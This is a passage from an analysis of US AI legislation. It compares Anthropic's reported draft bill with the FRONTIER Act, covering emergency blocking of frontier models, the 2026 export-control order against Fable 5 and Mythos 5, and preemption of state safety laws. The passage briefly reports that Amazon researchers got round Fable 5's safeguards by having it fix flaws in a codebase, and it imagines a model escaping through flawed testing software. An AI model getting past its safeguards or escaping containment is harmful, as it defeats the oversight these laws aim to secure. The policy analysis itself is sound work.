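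Those safeguards apply only to orders, however, and Mowshowitz himself worries particularly about threats. A Secretary could privately warn Heron's developer that an order would follow unless it cancelled a product or supported a government policy. If the company gave in, there would be no order for Congress to see. The best argument for the procedure in Anthropic's draft is that it would make such threats less effective, because the company would know that the Secretary had to convince a judge first.

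Congress could keep most of that protection without leaving a dangerous model on sale. It could let the Secretary's provisional order take effect immediately, as the FRONTIER Act does, but allow the developer to challenge it in court within a few days. The model would stay offline until the judge ruled, so an early lawsuit would add little danger. A Secretary with weak evidence could then expect to lose in a week or two, rather than being able to keep a company's main product off the market for 45 days without a court examining the evidence.

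## Would Anthropic's draft make blocking harder than it is today?

Some critics of Anthropic's draft think the government could stop a dangerous model more easily if Congress passed nothing at all. Their argument has three premises:

- Several federal and state bodies can restrain a dangerous model today.
- The draft would leave only the Commerce Department able to seek a block on the ground of catastrophic risk.
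- Commerce would have to win a difficult court case first.

The critics make this claim with different degrees of confidence. Hashim writes that the draft "arguably" makes it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Calvin says "likely", but only about court orders that block or restrict the development of frontier models. Mowshowitz says that in practice officials already take a model down first and argue about it later, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

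The court case would be difficult because the judge would not defer to Commerce. It is less clear how much power the government has now and how much of it the draft would remove.

### Federal powers today

Congress has never passed a law that expressly lets an official stop an AI model because it might cause a catastrophe. Officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

The most powerful of these is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce restrict exports of technology with military uses. Just Security, a legal journal, explains that Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. The statute also exempts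 Commerce's decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company challenging a letter generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a slower route. It can ask a federal court to stop an unfair business practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid. The FTC might argue that selling a model with worthless safeguards is unfair in this sense. That would be a weak argument if the likely victims had never used the model, but the FTC would not have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

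The government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but only with the developers' consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In early 2026 the White House was still urging Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. It then changed course, and President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity a few days before the House discussion draft appeared in June, as Axios reported. If voluntary tests show that a model is dangerous, officials still gain no power to stop it, so the tests are mainly useful here as evidence for using some other power.

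### The order against Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and gave a smaller group of customers Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter about both models from the Commerce Department. The trade news site Cyber Security News reports that Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

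The letter did not mention American users, but they lost access too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

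The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

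Amazon's finding shows that the safeguards had a weakness. But if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work, as Anthropic said, withdrawing Fable 5 alone would have made the public only slightly safer. The government did not have to publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whose account was more accurate.

The dispute ended in a negotiated settlement. In late June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 30 June, Lutnick posted that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, among other commitments. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to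 Bove (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July. According to Anthropic's statement in MLex (2026), the company could also release Mythos 5 to American organisations but still had to coordinate with the government before giving it to a wider group of partners.

### Was the order lawful?

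Commerce cited two legal provisions in its letter. The first lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second provision is an odd basis for banning all foreign nationals. A Canadian nurse using Fable 5 to plan hospital shifts would have lost access too, and Commerce did not say in the letter what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

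A more basic question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

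Commerce could reply that a foreign rival might copy the model by distillation, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. But according to the essay, programmers can also work backwards from finished software to its source code, with difficulty, and the rules on releases inside the United States still exclude finished software. This argument is persuasive because almost any online service reveals something about how it works.

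Rozenshtein is somewhat more favourable to the government and calls its authority plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might itself be an export. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests its members doubted existing law went that far.

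The President's emergency economic powers would probably not be a safer legal basis for blocking. They cover dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, but the statute exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this exemption covers a chatbot's answers.

The courts had little time to answer these questions. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the controls.

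The order therefore supports Mowshowitz's claim about practice better than Hashim's claim about law. Anthropic complied within hours even though it thought the order was wrong, and another developer would probably do the same. But a power that works mainly because companies do not want to defy the government is legally insecure, and a developer willing to sue might defeat it.

Under export controls, a developer that could verify nationality could also keep selling a dangerous model to US citizens and permanent residents, including anyone planning an attack. Its American staff could keep training the model and using it in-house. Both bills would let the government stop a model for everyone, which current law does not clearly allow.

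### What the states can do

State attorneys general can generally ask a court to stop a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and most can also sue over unfair business practices. Neither kind of case requires a risk of more than 50 casualties. Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, so a California judge's order could in practice affect users nationwide.

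These cases would be hard to win. An attorney general would have to prove the danger, probably without having tested the model thoroughly, and the judge would owe the state's experts no deference. In that respect, Commerce would face much the same task under Anthropic's draft. State courts are also more used to nuisances that have already harmed someone than to forecasts of what a new technology might do.

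State legislatures could make this easier by passing laws for that purpose. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. CSIS found a wider pattern in state legislation through June 2026, in which the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

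California has since passed two more laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires it to set up a register of AI auditors, according to IAPP. These laws would help the state learn about a dangerous model, but neither appears to let it suspend one. Hashim expects stronger state laws soon. If he is right, the draft would mostly deprive states of a power they were about to create, and a comparison with today understates the loss.

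### What would Anthropic's draft take away?

Anthropic's draft reportedly has an exclusivity clause, which makes one procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model on stated grounds. Stanciuc writes that the clause bars any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Both are summarising the text, and a single qualifying phrase can change the effect of such a clause.

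Cimino disputes part of this account. In the thread that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the blocking power "doesn't replace" the government's other national security authorities or export controls. As Anthropic's head of federal affairs, he is a good source on what the company intended. But a judge would interpret the words of the statute, and would give his thread little weight if they contradicted it.

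Both accounts could be true. The draft might bar other officials from suspending models in general but expressly preserve export controls, or it might bar only actions that an official justifies by citing one of the listed dangers. The published summaries don't make this clear, and much of the argument depends on it.

If the draft preserves export controls, Commerce could still act against Heron, the hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It could send the developer an "is informed" letter on 5 March 2030, the day after receiving the evaluator's report, and foreign users would lose access immediately. It could then ask a court to stop Heron for Americans as well. Commerce would therefore have at least as much power as it has now, plus a new way to seek a complete shutdown. Hashim's claim would then be mostly wrong at the federal level, although other agencies,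 such as the FTC, would still lose their power to block.

If the draft does not preserve export controls, Hashim is right. Commerce would lose the power it used to take Fable 5 offline in an evening, and would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The existing power is on weaker legal ground, but it would be more useful in an emergency because it works immediately, while going to court may take weeks.

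Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order in June because it wanted the government to block models only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. If the draft leaves export controls intact, as Cimino says, Commerce could send the same letter again without involving a judge or an evaluator. To protect developers from another order like that one, the draft would have to limit Commerce's existing powers.

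The case against the draft is stronger when it comes to state powers. Cimino says that the draft preserves state common law on liability and that Anthropic will make clearer that states can regulate a company's "capacity to shut down a model", but he doesn't say that state courts could still suspend a model. Liability normally means paying compensation after someone has been hurt. A rule on shutdown capacity would require a company to be able to shut down its model, but would not let the state order it to do so.

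Calvin's "likely" therefore seems justified for state courts. If Hashim has described the clause correctly, an attorney general who could now ask a judge to stop Heron would lose that option. The clause reportedly applies to catastrophic risks, so a state court might, perversely, still be able to suspend a model likely to kill 30 people but not one likely to kill 30,000.

It would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to Governor Newsom that officials should be able to ask courts to block risky models. If Anthropic meant state officials and state courts, its federal draft would have overridden the power the company was recommending.

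### The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause

The FRONTIER Act, which the critics prefer, also has an exclusivity clause. Under section 8(l), an emergency order is the only way for any federal department, agency, officer or employee, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers actions whose purpose or effect is to restrict a model, and it applies when the risk is all or a substantial part of the reason. An action that breaks the rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to stop it.

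Section 8(l) has no exception for export controls, and no other law can authorise such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. The export control statute doesn't, so on this ground the FRONTIER Act would clearly remove a power that Cimino says Anthropic's draft would keep. The Act would also prevent the FTC from asking a court to stop a model for the same reason.

Congress can limit the President in this way because export controls and emergency economic powers come from statutes. The President might claim some constitutional power to act anyway, for example during an armed attack. Since *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, courts have been most sceptical of such claims when the President acts against the expressed will of Congress.

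The word "imminent" narrows the clause considerably. If a model poses a catastrophic risk that is neither present nor impending, section 8(l) doesn't apply, and Commerce keeps whatever export powers it has. The same is true if the danger falls below the act's thresholds, or if the government is concerned about something else, such as a foreign army using the model to plan operations.

It is therefore uncertain whether section 8(l) would have stopped the Fable 5 order. Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon, which suggests that officials feared a danger on the act's list. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the usual export-control concern that technology will reach the wrong users. Anthropic would have had to prove that an imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the order. If it had succeeded, the letter would have been unenforceable.

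This gives a Secretary a reason to avoid the phrase "catastrophic risk". The Secretary could describe the same fear as a diversion risk to try to escape the act's deadlines, hearing and duty to notify Congress. The developer's right to sue is a useful check on this, and gives developers a clearer route to court than they now have against an export letter.

Commerce could have tried to use section 8 against Fable 5, and a provisional order would have taken effect just as quickly. Lutnick would first have had to make a preliminary determination that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The evidence Anthropic described would not have supported that, since help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and GPT-5.5 was on public sale. But no court could have reviewed the determination for up to 45 days, and the actual restrictions lasted only 18 days. Anthropic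 could have demanded a hearing and seen everything the Secretary had relied on, which might have shortened the dispute, but it might still have lost access to its own product for about as long.

### Could a state court still stop a model?

Section 8(l) binds only federal officials. Section 9 prevents states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. Outside assessment includes any requirement that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" in connection with releasing a model, so a state could not make companies wait for its permission before launching one.

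A court's order to stop selling a model it has found dangerous is different, because it doesn't require the developer to disclose, audit or report anything. Section 9 also preserves generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers, such as public nuisance law, so California's attorney general could probably still bring a nuisance case against Heron's developer. California might even be able to pass a new law allowing its courts to suspend dangerous models, if the law didn't rely on mandatory audits or approvals.

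Heron's developer could reasonably reply that Congress gave decisions about imminent catastrophes to the Secretary of Commerce and did not want 50 states making their own. Federal law can override a state rule that obstructs a federal scheme, even when Congress has not expressly said so. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that conflicted with federal policy on car safety, although the federal statute preserved common-law liability. The developer's argument would be strongest if the Secretary had examined Heron and decided to leave it on sale.

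The table shows who could restrain a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The entries for Anthropic's draft depend on the accounts of Hashim, Stanciuc and Cimino.

| Route | Today | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce uses export controls | Yes, on uncertain legal grounds | No | Yes, according to Cimino |
| Commerce uses a power designed for AI | No such power | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, by petition to a federal court |
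| FTC sues over an unfair practice | Possibly | No | Apparently not |
| State attorney general sues under general law | Possibly | Probably | Apparently not |
| State passes a law letting its courts suspend models | Yes | Possibly | Apparently not |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore also close some existing routes to blocking, and it would close the export-control route more clearly than Anthropic's draft would. Critics who object to the draft's exclusivity clause on principle should also object to section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act. They have a better argument about what each bill gives the government in return. The FRONTIER Act would replace the Secretary's doubtful power to act the same day with a secure one, while Anthropic's draft would let the government petition a judge.

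LawAI welcomed the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. After the Fable 5 order, LawAI argued that the government needed a transparent and legally sound way to deal with the national security risks of the most advanced models. That is a good reason to replace export letters with a proper procedure, as long as it is fast enough for an emergency.

State courts matter most when Commerce does nothing. If the Secretary ignored an IVO's warning about Heron, a state attorney general could probably sue in state court under the FRONTIER Act, though the developer would argue that federal law barred the suit. Under Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, the attorney general could not sue in any court. Congress could fix this in either bill by letting a state seek an order against a dangerous model under its general laws if the Secretary has not acted within a few days of a warning.

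## Which state laws would be overridden, and could the federal rules be tightened?

Both bills would override state laws on what AI developers disclose, who audits them and when they report incidents. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois consist mainly of these requirements, so if either bill passed, the public would depend largely on the federal rules that replaced them. Those rules will have to change as models do. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department tighten some of them, while only Congress could tighten the rules in Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim's description.

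### The three subjects in section 9

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act forbids states, cities and counties to adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- Risk disclosure, meaning what a developer must tell anyone about how it manages catastrophic risks, how its models performed in safety tests, or which of their abilities bear on those risks.
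- Outside auditing, meaning any assessment or certification of a developer's work on catastrophic risks by someone else. This includes rules that make a developer give an assessor its weights, training data or source code.
- Incident reporting, meaning reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

There are four exceptions. States can still apply general laws that don't target AI developers. They can regulate the businesses and people who use AI, for example through privacy or civil rights law, as long as this doesn't impose obligations on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models. They can protect children from harm by AI systems, and they can set conditions on their own governments' purchases. The last exception could be useful because California could refuse to buy from any developer that did not publish a detailed safety framework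 and hire a strict auditor.

Section 9 overrides much less than the June discussion draft would have. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to apply the June clause to any state law that worked mainly by changing how companies develop models, whatever its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the June draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Neither law is about catastrophic risk or incident reports, so both would probably survive section 9.

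Bullock said in July that giving up state laws on these same three subjects in exchange for robust federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise." Section 9 comes close to that, although its wording is loose in several places.

### What does "new" mean?

The act does not define "new", and whether the existing state laws stay in force could depend on its meaning. If it refers to obligations that a state creates after the act passes, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would stay in force and the act would override only later laws. If it refers to obligations that go beyond the federal ones, a state could enforce a copy of the federal rules but nothing stricter.

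Hashim assumes that the act would override all three laws. The act would ban states from enforcing requirements as well as adopting them, which gives him some support, since states mostly enforce laws they already have. But a state could reply that Congress must have included "new" for a reason. A cut-off date or a list of the overridden laws would settle the question.

The federal duties apply only to developers of frontier models, but section 9 restricts state rules for anyone who builds or owns "an artificial intelligence model". A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold, would have no federal duties, and it could argue that California may not impose any in these subjects either. California could answer that a state rule for smaller models isn't about catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk from a frontier developer's models. California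 has the better argument on disclosure and auditing, because section 9 ties both subjects to catastrophic risk.

The clause on incident reporting has no such tie, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that drafting problems could extend the act's preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers, and here the warning is justified. A state rule requiring the makers of diagnostic AI to report errors that injured patients would target developers and concern a safety incident, so none of the exceptions would clearly apply. Congress could fix this by replacing the quoted phrase with "critical safety incident", which section 2 already defines.

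States would keep some power over how developers behave. California could require a tested way to shut a model down, or make companies keep dangerous models on isolated computers, because neither rule concerns disclosure, audits or reports. But under section 9, auditing compliance with such a rule is a covered subject, so California could not make a developer hire an outside expert to check the isolated computers. The state might learn of a violation only from an employee, or after a model had escaped.

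### The Anthropic draft's exceptions

Stanciuc lists the same three subjects for Anthropic's draft, and Hashim says its preemption is mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's, apart from the limits on suspending models. In a thread Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino says states could still address child protection and whistleblowers, and that the draft preserves state common law on liability. Judges develop common law case by case, and it includes the rules that let injured people sue for negligence. If a developer skipped a safety test that all its competitors ran, and its model then helped a criminal disable a hospital, the patients could still sue.

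The FRONTIER Act has no express exception for whistleblower or liability laws, but it probably wouldn't override them. A law against firing whistleblowers doesn't regulate a developer's disclosures, audits or incident reports, and negligence law applies to everyone.

Cimino also says the draft's language favours the states wherever it is ambiguous. This could be valuable because the Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that judges should not presume in the states' favour when a federal statute has an express preemption clause. A state arguing over the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act would therefore start with no advantage. Congress should adopt Anthropic's tie-breaking rule if the draft's text matches Cimino's description.

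### What would happen to three state rules?

The table includes one provision from each state law. It assumes that the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act does not protect existing state laws from being overridden. Its entries for Anthropic's draft rely on Stanciuc and Hashim.

| State provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: penalties for breaking a published safety framework | Uncertain | Probably overridden |
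| New York's RAISE Act: reports of serious safety incidents to the state | Overridden | Overridden |
| Illinois's SB 315: outside audits | Overridden | Overridden |

SB 53 is the hardest case. Under section 9, California could no longer require developers to publish a framework, because that is disclosure. California could argue that developers must still keep the promises in their frameworks, because that duty governs conduct. A developer would answer that the penalty applies to a framework California required, so without that requirement there is nothing to enforce. If California lost, its attorney general could still opt in to the federal system and sue over breaches of the framework that section 4 requires.

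New York would lose little under the FRONTIER Act. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same as the federal deadline, and the state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports. Anthropic's draft might leave New York worse off. If it kept the 15-day deadline in the company's June framework, developers would have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. Published accounts of the draft do not mention sharing reports with states.

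Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors to have "demonstrated competence". Bullock thinks these requirements are too vague to guarantee a working audit system, because the company pays the auditor and the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. He expects that, by default, auditors will compete to cause companies the least trouble, and he sees the same problem in Anthropic's draft.

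The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit is worded much like Illinois's, so on its own it would be little improvement. Illinois residents would gain mainly from the licensed IVOs for the largest developers. Anthropic's draft would replace Illinois's audit, which has vague standards, with an evaluation that apparently has no standards.

### When would the state rules end?

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act's preemption would take effect immediately, while the private market for assessing developers would take years to set up. If the act became law on 1 March 2027 and did override existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing its framework requirement that day, but the federal requirement would not begin until 1 March 2028. New York might go without mandatory incident reports until 28 August 2027, when Commerce's reporting channel would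 be due. The first IVO report might not arrive until May 2029.

Most companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but for a year they could weaken or break them without a penalty under either law. Congress could easily avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty starts.

Carson's other complaint is that section 9 has no expiry date. The June discussion draft would have overridden more state laws, but only for three years. The draft's transparency and auditing requirements would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Nobody has reported an expiry date in Anthropic's draft.

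An expiry date would give AI companies a reason to support a new federal law, because without one the states would regain their powers. But the June version had a serious flaw, because if Congress had failed to agree on a renewal, the federal duties would have ended too and the states would have had to rebuild their own systems. It would be better for only the preemption to expire.

Even a three-year block on state laws may be too long. Bullock worried that the June draft would block stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects the dangers to be greater and harder to deny. He described the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a foundation for later efforts. Section 9 would indefinitely stop states from building on those laws in the three subjects.

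### Anthropic's case for a national standard

Cimino writes that since 2024 Anthropic has supported overriding state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He says any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and thinks common federal rules make sense for incident reports and public disclosure of testing. He notes that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't constrain regulation.

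A single standard would save developers some work. Without one, a developer might have to report the same model escape to Commerce, California and New York, each with its own form and deadline. Those reports would be a small burden for a company that spends billions on AI. Separate audits for several states would be a greater burden, because each could take months of staff time.

Bullock gives a better reason for federal rules. Commerce has decades of experience writing complicated technical regulations, and he argues that no state agency can match it. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under RAISE, but he doubts that it could regulate California software companies as rigorously. These are good reasons for Congress to act, but it could do so without stopping states from adding to the federal rules.

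Cimino compares Anthropic's approach with federal law on nuclear power and high-risk medical devices. Those laws override state rules, but they also give federal agencies far more authority than Anthropic's draft reportedly would. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor and can tighten its safety rules. The Food and Drug Administration examines the riskiest devices before anyone can sell them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many injury lawsuits over devices that had passed this review, partly because the review was so demanding. Anthropic's draft is better for injured people because it keeps liability, but it apparently includes no comparable review or power to write safety rules. Mowshowitz replied to Cimino that the draft was not a "very strong federal standard", and he is right, going by the published accounts.

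Cimino's promise to leave room for state standards on evaluators would be a substantial change, giving states more power than the FRONTIER Act does. Illinois could require evaluators to have proper qualifications, and a developer that wanted one report for the whole country would have to choose an evaluator that met the strictest state's standards. But this would recreate the differences between states that a national standard is supposed to remove. Letting Commerce set the standards would be simpler.

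His promise to let states regulate a company's ability to shut down a model would matter less, because such rules fall outside the three subjects. It would mainly protect those rules if a developer argued that the federal law left no room for them.

Amodei went further in a post on 7 December, writing that the draft's preemption was too broad and that federal rules should be mainly a floor rather than a ceiling. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces the post in Chinese translation. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states can set a higher one. If Congress treated AI rules the same way, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal one were 15 days. That would be a major change from both the leaked draft and section 9. But Amodei wrote that he wasn't sure the company would draft legislative language again, so the wording Cimino promised may never appear.

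### What could Commerce tighten?

If states can no longer strengthen the rules on disclosure and auditing, the federal power to do so matters much more. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act gives most of that power to the Under Secretary, through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and their yearly review.

Bullock's account of SB 53 shows why minimum requirements are useful. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that, in Bullock's words, describes its practices "in cursory and general terms". California has no realistic way to make xAI provide the detail that its competitors do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could specify by rule what an adequate framework must contain, and a developer that ignored the rule could face daily penalties.

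The Under Secretary could also change the rules in response to events. Suppose a model escapes in September 2028 through a flaw in widely used testing software. The Under Secretary could propose a rule requiring every framework to include regular checks for such flaws, then take comments from companies and the public and issue the final version the following spring. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so they would then have to carry out the checks.

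A developer could argue that Commerce may decide which topics a framework covers but not which precautions a company takes, because Section 4 requires a framework to include information about "how" the company carries out various tasks. A judge would interpret the statute independently, and Bullock notes that courts have lately been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Congress should say expressly that the minimum requirements can include specific precautions.

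Only Congress could change other parts of the act. The Under Secretary can demand more information in incident reports but can't shorten the 72-hour deadline, add to the list of catastrophic risks, lower the threshold of 50 casualties, or make smaller developers hire an IVO.

### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary can change which developers the act covers only by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, so any change would narrow the act. They must consider an increase at least every two years. The stated aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest.

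A rule that permits only increases makes sense for the dollar figures, because inflation would otherwise bring smaller companies into the higher tiers, but it makes little sense for computing power. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take only 5 × 10^25 in 2028. A new developer could then build an equally dangerous model without any duties under the act, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, because those orders apply only to frontier developers.

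The act tells the Under Secretary to take advances in efficiency into account, but such advances are mostly a reason to lower the computing threshold, which the act doesn't allow. Congress should allow the threshold to be lowered as well as raised. Until then, states might be able to regulate models below the threshold, but they would first have to win the dispute over how broadly section 9 applies.

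### Is Anthropic's draft too rigid?

Anthropic's draft reportedly gives Commerce no power to set standards and also overrides state laws, so Hashim argues that only Congress could make stronger rules. He calls this "indefensible" given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to advance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, told him that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

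The argument depends on Congress being slow, which it has been so far. Three states passed frontier AI laws in less than a year, while Congress passed none. If evaluators discovered in 2028 that a standard test no longer detected dangerous biological knowledge, Congress might take years to require a better one.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could still improve their methods voluntarily, and judges could still raise the standard of care in negligence cases as good practice improved. A developer that still used an outdated test in 2030 might lose a lawsuit for that reason. But a negligence case normally begins after someone has been hurt, and a careless developer would not hire the evaluators most likely to adopt a harder test. Hashim and Purser are right that the draft needs a way to update its rules before a disaster.

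According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the draft's problems other than preemption. This is a weak answer if the draft passes first, because states would lose their powers as soon as it became law, and companies content with the existing rules would have little reason to help pass a second bill. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by giving Commerce a general power to update the rules, even without yet knowing what the updates should contain.

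### The risks of giving Commerce more power

An agency that can strengthen rules can usually weaken them too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and Bullock writes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. An Under Secretary who shared that view could set minimum requirements that xAI's brief framework would meet, or relax stricter ones at a yearly review. States could not make up for weak federal rules, because section 9 applies whether those rules are strong or weak.

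The Under Secretary could also use the rules against a developer that had quarrelled with the administration, by writing a requirement that only that developer's models would struggle to meet. Anthropic might worry about this because of the order against Fable 5.

Amodei argues against broad discretion because agencies with arbitrary power over releases often approve things too easily when nobody forces them to follow a disciplined process. He thinks agencies that have to justify their decisions, for example to a court, tend to be more rigorous and stricter in practice. The claim is plausible but unproven. He gave no examples, and he was defending the use of courts to block models.

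Even if Amodei is right, his argument does not justify withholding the power to write rules. Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to follow the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a proposal, considering comments and explaining the final decision. A company can then ask a court to overturn a rule that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute. The agency therefore has to justify its rules in much the way Amodei recommends. The procedure also makes it harder to target a single company, since competitors and judges can see the reasons for the rule.

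It offers less protection against an official who wants to do very little. If an agency misses a legal deadline to issue a rule, a court can order it to act, but the case may take years and the resulting rule can still be weak. Congress could guard against this by letting states enforce their own laws on frameworks, audits and incidents until adequate federal rules were in force, and again if Commerce later weakened those rules.

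Bullock accepts that Commerce might do a poor job at first, but thinks the powers would still be worth having because a frightening incident could change the administration's mind. The Under Secretary could then start writing stricter rules under the FRONTIER Act the same week, whereas an equally determined official under Anthropic's draft would have to wait for Congress to act.

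## Why did Anthropic circulate this draft, and what has it changed?

Anthropic first defended the draft, then offered to correct part of it. In December its chief executive called the draft a hurried attempt and said he had not read it. Critics blame the draft on commercial interest or fear of the Trump administration, while the company cites a divided Congress and drafting mistakes.

### Anthropic's changing account

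On 16 October an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework. The spokesperson called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny. A few days later Cimino conceded the preemption wording was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc reports, but he still described the draft as a translation of the framework.

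Amodei gave a fuller account on 7 December, in a long post on X replying to a critic. 凤凰网 published a full Chinese translation. Amodei writes that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in formal language, and that he told the team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about it. He lists two mistakes: the team packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and it made the preemption too broad. He says he had not read the text because the company was not making a major effort to get it passed.

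EconoTimes reported that Amodei said the team had gone beyond its intended task. The full translation has no such line, and in it Amodei says he approved the work and was ultimately responsible for the mistakes. The translation is better evidence than a short news report, although it may lose some nuance.

Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's. He says the text was not a complete plan for AI safety legislation, or even a first draft of one. In October the spokesperson had called it a bill and said Congress should act on its policies. A congressional aide who received it in September could reasonably have assumed it contained what Anthropic wanted.

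### How much can a drafting error explain?

Amodei's explanation fits the preemption clause best, because the clause conflicted with what Anthropic was doing in the states. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger AI safety laws and so raise the standard nationwide. The draft would have stopped states from passing such laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

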